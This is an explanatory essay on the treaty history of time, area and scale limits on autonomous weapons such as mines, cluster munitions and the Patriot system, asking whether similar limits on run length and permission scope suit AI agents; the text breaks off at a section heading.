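# Limits on how long, where and at what scale autonomous weapons may operate, and what they imply for AI agents

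## What is being limited, and why weapons are compared with AI agents

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Sea mines have worked this way for more than a century. Newer examples include drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, and guns that defend warships against missiles. Many states want binding international limits on such weapons, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that helps states develop the law of armed conflict. Some of the proposed limits concern how long a weapon may operate, over what area, and how many attacks it may make before a person has to decide again.

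A similar question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input between them. A person can start an agent and not check what it has done until hours later. Whether the case for limiting weapons also applies to AI agents depends on what the limits are for, which depends in turn on how some terms are defined.

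### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper for governments, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, sensor readings trigger the attack without further human input. The sensors may pick up heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon matches these readings against a target profile, which is the general pattern of signals, such as the radar signature of a type of warship, that triggers an attack. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, had already proposed using the concept to help define these weapons and write rules about them.

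Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no human input to select and attack a target. An engagement is one instance of the weapon applying force to a target. For example, a crew activates a contact mine by laying and arming it at sea. Its target profile is very crude, because anything heavy that touches the casing matches it. The engagement occurs when a hull touches the casing weeks later and the mine explodes, without anyone having chosen that ship or that time.

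An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also counts the rapid-fire guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, the systems that protect vehicles by intercepting incoming projectiles, and certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that wait in the air for a target. According to the short summary of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the user of any of these weapons does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC resists the common description of the weapon as making "a decision". A human makes the decision when activating the weapon, with less information than someone aiming a rifle would have.

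Much advanced military technology falls outside the definition. Flying its own route does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, nor does locking on to a truck that an operator has picked out make a missile one. The ICRC's *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, a statement to an earlier round of UN talks, identifies selecting and attacking targets as the functions that matter for law and ethics, so autonomy in movement or navigation is irrelevant. Decision-support software, which analyses data and may recommend targets to an officer, is also excluded. Even sophisticated AI software of this kind falls outside a definition that covers a mine from 1907, because the officer still picks the target, at least formally. If the officer approves each recommendation in a few seconds, that raises a different concern.

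Armed forces already strictly limit how they use most autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they generally use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC fears that these limits are loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in loitering munitions for offensive use.

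### What the user has to judge, and what the limits do

The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds people, and a weapon can neither comply with it nor break it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) sets out the three principles that matter most here.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to violate either of the other two rules.

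All three depend on facts that change, sometimes quickly. The ICRC notes that if an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a lawful target only while it is used that way. Someone firing a guided missile at it can check its use shortly beforehand, but someone activating an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

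Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether several strikes make up one attack or several. The ICRC holds that each engagement is an attack and that it begins when the weapon is activated, because only then can a human make the judgement the law requires. If the attack began when the sensors found their target, the law would require a judgement when nobody was making one. The ICRC's interpretation fits the purpose of the rules, but not all states have accepted it.

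The three limits reduce what the user has to foresee. A duration limit caps how long a system may operate before a person must decide again. A doctor sets one by prescribing pills for thirty days and asking to see the patient before renewing. An area limit caps the geographical area in which a weapon may operate (the ICRC says "geographical scope"), much as a boundary wire keeps a robot mower out of the neighbour's flower beds. A scale limit caps how much a system may do in one operation, such as the number of engagements. Similarly, many contactless bank cards require the PIN after a certain number of payments, in case the card has been stolen.

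One kind of limit cannot replace another. For example, a sea mine can engage only once but may wait for years, while a ship's gun may fire on a dozen missiles in a few minutes and then stop.

### The treaty under which states discuss them

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the convention itself contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over after a war. Any member state may propose a further protocol. States banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, before anyone had used them. A group of government experts has worked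 on autonomous weapons since 2017, and the member states review the treaty every five years.

States party to the convention decide by consensus, which means that no state formally objects, as the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026). Consensus requires less than unanimity, since a state can let a text pass and still put its reservations on record, but one state can block all the others. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the practice is more a tradition than an explicit rule, since delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote.

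The arrangement keeps militarily powerful states in the negotiations, including some that see no need for new rules. It also slows progress, and Ebo and Prizeman describe how frustrated governments went outside the UN to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. It has produced little on autonomous weapons so far. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the review conference of November 2026 ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. As a precedent for limiting AI agents, weapons law therefore offers treaties in force on mines and cluster munitions, but only proposals for the broader class of autonomous weapons.

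### AI agents, runs and permission scopes

Researchers do not agree on a definition of an AI agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues' survey of 30 widely used products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), used four conditions instead of proposing a new definition. A system had to work with minimal human oversight, pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, act directly on its surroundings through software tools, and handle vague requests and new tasks. In practice, pursuing a goal without step-by-step instructions meant using tools at least three times in a row without human help, and acting directly meant having permission to change things on a computer as well as read them. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both met the conditions.

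Most agents still stop to ask for approval at some point, so *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes most of them as less than fully autonomous. The people who build and set up an agent decide how often it stops. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice that need not follow from capability, so a developer can make the same model, with the same tools, more or less dependent on its user. If a model's intelligence fixed its autonomy, limits on duration or scale could do little to change it.

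A run is one period of an AI agent's work between two human decisions to let it proceed. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent at six in the evening to move the shop's payment code to a new version of a software library, and then goes home. The agent reads the files, rewrites the code, runs the tests and fixes what fails. At eleven it stops, leaving proposed changes for the developer to read in the morning. This run lasts five hours and may contain several hundred actions.

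People already work like this. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of the developer's code repositories. Claude Code fixes failing tests and builds features that Holloran requested the night before, then submits the changes for review. Holloran reads and accepts them, and the next session continues from there. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's claim that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

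The permission scope is the set of accounts, files, networks and tools that an agent is allowed to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a close equivalent, "action space", which covers the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. In the online shop example, the scope might include the payment code and a test server but exclude the live database of customers' card details. The permission scope is the obvious counterpart to an area limit, but it doesn't depend on physical distance, so it may include a server on another continent while excluding a folder on the same disk.

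### The argument from precedent

With these terms in place, the argument for carrying the limits over runs as follows.

1. The user of an autonomous weapon judges the situation at activation, because after that the weapon needs no human input.
2. That judgement becomes less reliable as the operation lasts longer, covers a larger area and includes more actions.
3. Rules should therefore cap duration, area and scale.
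4. The user of an AI agent is in a similar position, judging the situation at the start of a run and then leaving the agent to act in circumstances the user has not seen.
5. Similar caps on AI agents may therefore be justified.

Step 2 combines two effects. Longer durations and larger areas make the original judgement more outdated. The ICRC says that changes in the surroundings become more likely, and larger, as the area and duration grow. More actions don't necessarily make the judgement more outdated, but they give a mistake more chances to do harm. Suppose each engagement has a 1% chance of hitting something the user failed to foresee, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error is about 10% over ten engagements (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% over a hundred. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a target profile matches civilian trucks, the weapon may strike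 every civilian truck it meets. A scale limit would not prevent the first of these errors, but it would stop the later ones.

Step 3 holds only if caps do something that close supervision would not. An operator who watches throughout and can switch the weapon off keeps making new judgements, so the judgement made at activation matters less. The ICRC asks for both caps and supervision, partly because some weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene.

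Step 4 makes the analogy, and it is the easiest step to doubt. Holloran's agents propose changes that wait for a human to accept them, whereas nobody can review an explosion before it takes effect. The law of war also does not require a software developer to judge every possible action of an agent in advance. But an agent with permission to send messages or delete files can take actions its user cannot undo, and the user may learn of them only after the run is over.

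The history of weapons rules, from sea mines to the talks of 2026, tests steps 1 to 3 because it can show whether governments reasoned this way and whether the caps they wrote helped. Steps 4 and 5 need other evidence, which the later sections take from civilian technology and AI agents. The doctrine of meaningful human control links the two bodies of evidence. It holds that people must keep enough knowledge of a system, and enough influence over it, to direct its effects and answer for them.

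## 1907 to 2008: time, area and number limits on mines and cluster munitions

The oldest treaty limits on autonomous weapons are rules about mines. The ICRC counts a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon only if a person or object that comes near sets it off. This excludes command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off by pressing a switch while watching the road. A pressure plate responds only to weight, so a mine laid for infantry also explodes when a farmer steps on it.

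Mines are also a hard case for the argument from precedent, because a mine can explode long after the judgement made when it was activated. A minefield beside a front line may have only soldiers near it in March but returning villagers by September. Governments have tried to address this by limiting how long mines stay live, where armed forces may lay them and, for cluster munitions, how many explosive submunitions one munition may release.

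### The Hague, 1907: one hour for drifting mines

The governments that met at The Hague in 1907 restricted sea mines to protect peaceful shipping. They considered a ban impossible in the circumstances, according to the preamble of their Convention VIII, which the U.S. Department of State reprints in full.

Under the strictest rule, armed forces may lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the minelayer's control. The hour may therefore start after the mines are activated. If a crew drops mines in front of a pursuing ship and stays to watch them, the hour has not yet started. The time limit also restricts the area, since a mine in a two-knot current can drift only about two nautical miles in an hour.

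Anchored mines have no fixed time limit. The states at war promise only "to do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. An anchored mine that breaks loose from its mooring must become harmless immediately, as must a torpedo that misses its target. If the states stop watching a minefield, they must tell shipowners where it is as soon as military needs permit. After the war, each state must remove its own mines.

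The rule on location is weaker still. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coasts and ports "with the sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so it does not apply if a commander can cite even one warship in the harbour as another target. The convention does not restrict where mines may be laid in the open sea.

Two further clauses weakened the convention. States that did not yet own mines of the required design promised to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applied only if every state fighting in a war had joined it, so a single state that had not joined released all the others. According to the legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. According to the same article, the convention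 nevertheless influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

### Amended Protocol II, 1996: fences or timers

States wrote their first landmine rules into the CCW in 1980, soon found them inadequate and revised them in 1996. The revised version, the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, covers mines on land, including in civil wars. Armed forces that lay anti-personnel mines by hand have two ways to comply.

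One is an area limit with supervision. Armies may use mines that stay live indefinitely if they mark the perimeter, fence it or otherwise keep civilians out, have soldiers monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. The warning signs must be red or orange, and triangular ones must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres. An army that loses the ground to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear the minefield, even though its soldiers can no longer watch it. The enemy force that takes over must maintain the protections as far as it can.

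The other way is to limit how long the mines last. Outside a marked and guarded area, they must destroy or disable themselves. Mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees are an exception. Soldiers may use these without a fence or a timer for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays right beside them and keeps civilians away.

The protocol treats close supervision and a time limit as alternatives, at least for mines laid by hand. In 1996 governments required the time limit where they could not count on supervision. This matters for step 3 of the argument from precedent, which holds only if caps do something that supervision would not.

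They could count on it least with remotely delivered mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter over ground the user may not control. Anti-personnel mines of this kind must always switch themselves off. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when a vital component, such as the battery, is irreversibly exhausted. With both features, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

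If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the annex allows up to 1,000 to remain on day 30 and up to 10 to still work on day 120. If self-destruction only just meets the annex's standard, the backup must disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000, so it can fail in at most 1% of them. This requires that the faults that prevent self-destruction do not usually stop the backup too. The 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, and a deminer cannot assume that any particular one is safe.

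These figures are standards for how manufacturers design and build the mines. The protocol specifies no test, and it provides for annual reports and consultations but no inspections. States could delay compliance for existing stocks by up to nine years. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate.

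### The ban of 1997 and the American objection

The next year most governments chose to ban anti-personnel mines rather than limit their use. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty prohibits landmines designed to be triggered by a person, whether or not they have a timer. In the ICRC's account, an overwhelming majority of states judged that fences, monitoring and time limits did not do enough to address these mines' indiscriminate effects.

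A timer shortens the period of danger, but it does not change what sets the mine off. On day 3, a mine with a timer beside a village path can kill a child as easily as one without. The 1996 rules had also allowed mines that stayed live indefinitely, provided they were behind a guarded fence, which protects people only while someone maintains it.

The signatories did not extend this reasoning to anti-vehicle mines, which remain lawful. CCW members later tried to negotiate a separate agreement on them. According to a paper in UNODA's archive, the coordinator of those talks said in 2006 that the most controversial issues included how long such a mine may stay live (its "active life") and whether detectors must be able to find it. The talks produced no new protocol.

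The United States stayed outside the ban and defends self-destructing mines. The Department of War (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, distinguishes them from "persistent" mines, which can remain a hazard indefinitely. It considers the risk to civilians low enough if mines reliably switch themselves off within a period suited to the threat. Such mines also slow an attacking force, push it towards ground where defenders can concentrate fire, and reduce the number of troops needed.

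If the main harm comes after the fighting, when people return to their fields, a working timer prevents most of it. The ICRC objects that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy an attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions. The mechanism does not protect a civilian who walks into the field before the timer runs out. The American case also depends on the timers working, and there is evidence about that from the 1991 Gulf War.

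### How often the timers failed

US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War and, as far as the records show, no persistent ones. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the results in *Military Operations* (2002). Most of the mines came from Gator cluster bombs, which scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. Crews set the mines to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put the self-destruct mechanism's reliability at 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000. Pentagon officials later claimed better performance, telling *The Washington Times* (2020) that an anti-personnel mine had a 6-in-a-million chance of being active after its set period.

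At a failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 of the 118,000 mines would have been left. The contractor CMS, which cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

The Department of Defense (2004) disputed this, replying that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and so overstated the failure rate. Submunitions, the small explosives that a larger munition scatters, did litter the area, but CMS counted nearly 118,000 of them separately from the mines. A discrepancy in the count of RAAMs, a type of artillery-fired anti-tank mine, is harder to dismiss. CMS reported 746 failed RAAMs, while the Pentagon said it had fired only 432. Either the clearance teams misidentified some objects or the firing records were incomplete, and the GAO could not establish which.

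That discrepancy does not affect the Gator figures. CMS found 1,046 Gator mines, and the services reported using 116,770, which gives a failure rate of about 0.9%, roughly 90 times the official rate. The true rate would be higher if other sectors also contained failed mines. It would be lower if US forces dropped many more mines than they recorded, which some Pentagon experts thought possible. A Pentagon programme manager who visited the clearance operation considered its records thorough and accurate, and the department offered no alternative count.

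A later Army study, from 2000, put the dud rate of RAAM mines above 7% with short timers and above 10% with long ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed. The auditors' breakdown lists one hazardous dud, one mine that exploded late, six that exploded early and 24 that never armed. A "dud rate" therefore overstates how many live mines remain.

| Figure | Failure rate | Out of 10,000 mines |
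|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, maximum not self-destructed at day 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Pentagon's stated failure rate for self-destruction | 0.01% | 1 |
| Gator mines found in one Kuwaiti sector | about 0.9% | about 90 |
| RAAM anti-tank mines, Army study of 2000 | over 7% to over 10% | over 700 to over 1,000 |

The Gator mines might therefore have met the day-30 standard that states adopted five years later, though they fell far short of the Pentagon's own claim. It is less clear whether they would have met the 120-day standard, which allows one working mine in a thousand, or about 117 Gator mines. CMS found 1,046 that had not self-destructed, about nine times as many. Its staff treated them as hazardous, and some believed they had seen Gator mines explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war. But a mine that explodes in extreme heat may no longer work as a mine,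 and nobody established how many of the 1,046 still worked.

Field conditions probably explain part of the gap. According to Army manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. The Pentagon said all US mines since 1970 had used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so a flaw could affect several types at once.

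Some evidence also supports the American side. Mines killed or injured 81 US personnel in the war, and the services attributed none of these cases to American mines. American mines may still have caused some casualties, because nobody could properly identify the mine or other ordnance that caused 142 of them, including some of the 81. CMS destroyed about 350,000 landmines in its sector, including Iraqi stockpiles, so leftover American mines were a small part of the problem. Even with a 1% failure rate, mines with timers are far better than persistent mines, which have no timer. The auditors did not examine harm to civilians after the war.

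Timers also do little for people who don't know that a minefield exists. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and American ground units ended up manoeuvring through the minefields. Neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where the mines were or how long they would last. Disposal teams that know when the mines landed wait 22 days before approaching, one and a half times the longest timer setting.

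### Withdrawals from the ban, and current US policy

By late 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty bound 166 countries, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Five of them, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice of withdrawal that year. Human Rights Watch condemned the move as an unnecessary danger to civilians in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The last of the five withdrawals, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift.

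Ukraine has tried to "suspend" the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. The ICRC credits the treaty with greatly reducing the number of mine victims since 1997. But mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition.

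US policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president. The Obama administration prohibited US forces from using them outside the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020 the White House cancelled that area limit, saying it could put US troops at a severe disadvantage. The Biden administration pledged in 2022 not to develop, produce or acquire such mines, then agreed in 2024 to send some to Ukraine. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* criticises this reversal.

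In December 2025 the Department of War replaced the Biden rules with an interim policy that applies until the secretary signs a new one. US forces may still use only mines built to self-destruct within 30 days and to deactivate themselves if that fails. This rule covers all mines, including hand-laid and anti-vehicle mines, which makes it stricter in scope than the 1996 protocol. The policy also requires continued checks on how reliably stockpiled mines deactivate themselves. It drops the general limit on where mines may be used, sets no express geographic limits in its place, and leaves the decision to use mines to the regional and other senior commanders who run major operations.

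### Cluster munitions, 2008: fewer than ten

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a target. A single attack may release hundreds or many thousands of them, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introduction to the 2008 treaty of that name. The treaty bans these weapons but exempts some similar munitions. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it.

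This limits scale and also sets requirements on sensing and duration. A qualifying shell might release two submunitions over a column of tanks. Each submunition searches for one vehicle and destroys itself if it finds none. A qualifying munition can make at most nine engagements.

Limiting the number of submunitions leaves fewer duds even if reliability does not improve. One American rocket system used in the Gulf War carried 644 M77 submunitions. The Pentagon had expected 2% to 4% of submunitions to fail, but one of its documents put the rate for the M77 at 10% to 20%, which would leave between 64 and 129 unexploded. At the same rate, nine submunitions would leave one or two. The cap also counters the incentive to make up for duds by firing more submunitions. When tests in 1990 found more than 40% duds in two lots of artillery submunitions, the test document suggested doing this, which would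 have left still more duds on the ground.

However, the limit applies to each munition rather than to the whole attack, so it restricts weapon design more than the number of submunitions a commander may use in a day. An army can fire a hundred qualifying shells with two submunitions each, releasing two hundred in total, provided that it obeys the general law of war. The treaty also expressly excludes mines.

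Numbers of this kind are easier to check than the promises of 1907, because nobody can measure whether a navy did its "utmost". An auditor can multiply 118,000 by 0.01% and compare the result with what deminers find. In Kuwait, that comparison came after the war and depended on a clearance contractor's records from one sector and on incomplete records of use. A state that wants to rely on a duration limit needs to test the timers in sand and snow as well as on a proving ground, and to record when and where each timer starts.

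Supporters of the ban objected to what a mine does while it is working properly, so a more reliable timer would not have resolved their objection. Most states judged that a weapon any passer-by could trigger was unacceptable for any length of time, though they continued to accept anti-vehicle mines. The older limits still matter because a state that leaves the ban remains bound by Amended Protocol II if it has joined that protocol.

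## 2012 to 2019: meaningful human control

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions regulate particular devices, down to the number of submunitions in a shell. Autonomous weapons as a whole are too varied to regulate this way. In March 2012 the campaign group Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. A year later it proposed requiring meaningful human control over each individual attack, a test that such robots would fail.

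The test was a response to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had issued a doctrine note about drones that search an area for a type of target and report to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let such a drone fire based on its own sensors. It also considered this legal if the control system properly assessed distinction and proportionality.

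Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough for meaningful human control. Otherwise a government could describe almost any weapon as under human control. Article 36 listed three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

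Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give an example that shows why the second requirement needs the first. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot, but without knowing what the weapon will hit or why.

### What control requires

Two papers written for the early UN talks tried to say what control consists of. The later one, by Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, gives four elements:

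- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. If it breaks, it should degrade gracefully rather than fail catastrophically.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate.
- A human acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
- People are accountable for the result, and know in advance that they will be.

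"Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do. Roff and Moyes also allow another system or process to intervene when a human would be too slow. An automatic cut-off, such as a mine's self-destruct timer, might therefore satisfy that part of the third element, even though nobody makes a new judgement when it operates.

Horowitz, a political scientist, and Scharre, a defence analyst, start from how armed forces already use weapons. They ask for three things: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control.

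Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control does not require a general power to call off an attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against these weapons, had demanded this power in 2014, along with "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has ever been able to recall a stone from a sling, and that soldiers have attacked targets they could not see since at least the invention of the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. In their view, the pilot still has meaningful control because the pilot understands what the missile will do and judges whether to fire it.

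This disagreement affects how important limits are, because the user of a weapon that nobody can recall can rely only on the judgement made at activation. Horowitz and Scharre do mention limits on time and area as features of a controllable weapon. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite, includes time constraints among its design requirements.

### Why control needs a bounded attack

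The words "individual attacks" in Article 36's proposal bring time and area into the doctrine from the start. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that humans must exercise judgement over each attack, and that they must do so at the tactical level, where commanders direct a particular fight, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough. An autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

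Roff and Moyes write that a commander is likely to be less able to predict outcomes when a weapon operates over a wider area, for longer or in a more complex environment, or when the weapon itself is less predictable. Suppose a commander has watched a valley through a drone's camera all morning, and activates a weapon that will strike armoured vehicles there for the next half-hour. The commander knows where the village is and which roads civilians have been using. If the same order covered the whole province for three days, the commander would know little more than that enemy vehicles were probably somewhere in it.

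An army could try to avoid this problem by calling the three-day operation one attack, so that a single judgement covered all of it. Roff and Moyes see this as a real danger and a reason why telling states to obey existing law isn't enough. If the meaning of "attack" can expand to fit whatever a new weapon can do, the duty to judge each attack requires less and less.

However, they do not say where an attack ends. They accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, and that the law does not settle how close together the targets must be or how long the attack may last. Article 36 also accepted that an attack could include several target objects. The doctrine therefore gives a reason why time and area must be limited, but no figures.

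### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reached similar limits by a different argument. He set law and morality aside, assumed that the weapon could do its job lawfully in most conditions, and asked what would happen when it failed.

Scharre's central concept is damage potential, the amount of harm a failing system could do before a human corrected it. This depends on the task and the surroundings, since a failure can do more harm with a bomb than with a taser, and more in a city than on a test range. It also depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to notice the failure and respond.

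Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. An aircrew fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar site, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long. If the same fault made both treat a friendly radar as hostile, the Harpy would be more likely to come across one. Each of these weapons can hit only one target, but Scharre also imagines a reusable drone with several missiles and no human supervision, which might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

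A simple calculation shows how the different limits would work. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks *r* wrong targets an hour, stops after *t* hours and carries *m* munitions. It can make no more than *r* × *t* wrong attacks, and never more than *m*. With six wrong attacks an hour and 20 munitions:

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| An operator notices and stops it after ten minutes | 1 |
| No supervision, scale limit of three engagements | 3 |
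| No supervision, duration limit of one hour | 6 |
| No supervision and no limit | 20 |

An area limit would work mainly by reducing *r*, because fewer wrong targets would be within reach. Step 3 of the argument from precedent requires that caps add something to supervision. In the table, the one-hour limit adds nothing if the operator is alert, but it matters when the operator is absent, distracted or cut off from the weapon.

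As with cluster munitions, however, a limit on each weapon does not cap the total across all weapons. Scharre points out that identical weapons share software flaws, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way at once. Thousands of human soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

Scharre doubts that testing can remove the problem. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions, and even a very unlikely failure will eventually happen if a system encounters enough aircraft, vehicles or people.

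### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

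The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and both of the Tornado's crew members died.

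The inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio challenge with a friendly code, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

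Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a battery fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the system already had a target, so the order amounted to a command to fire. A missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

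The military investigation attributed the second shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned colleagues in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. After the war, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

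The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also looked beyond the individual crews. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But the system was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack rather than a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

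Limits on duration, area or scale would probably have saved none of the three people, because both episodes were over quickly and a single engagement was enough to kill. The Tornado's attackers lacked information and time. According to Scharre, they approved the shot, so the battery was not operating as an autonomous weapon. In the second case, the officer did not understand or did not remember what the order would make the system do. These are failures of the elements that Roff and Moyes list.

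Scharre nevertheless regards the Patriot as evidence for human control, because people halted the system after each accident. He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft. This is plausible because the fault that led to the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, and Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But the second shooting happened after people had already changed the procedure. Human intervention may have kept the number of accidents low, but two cases are too few to tell by how much.

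### Too vague to be law?

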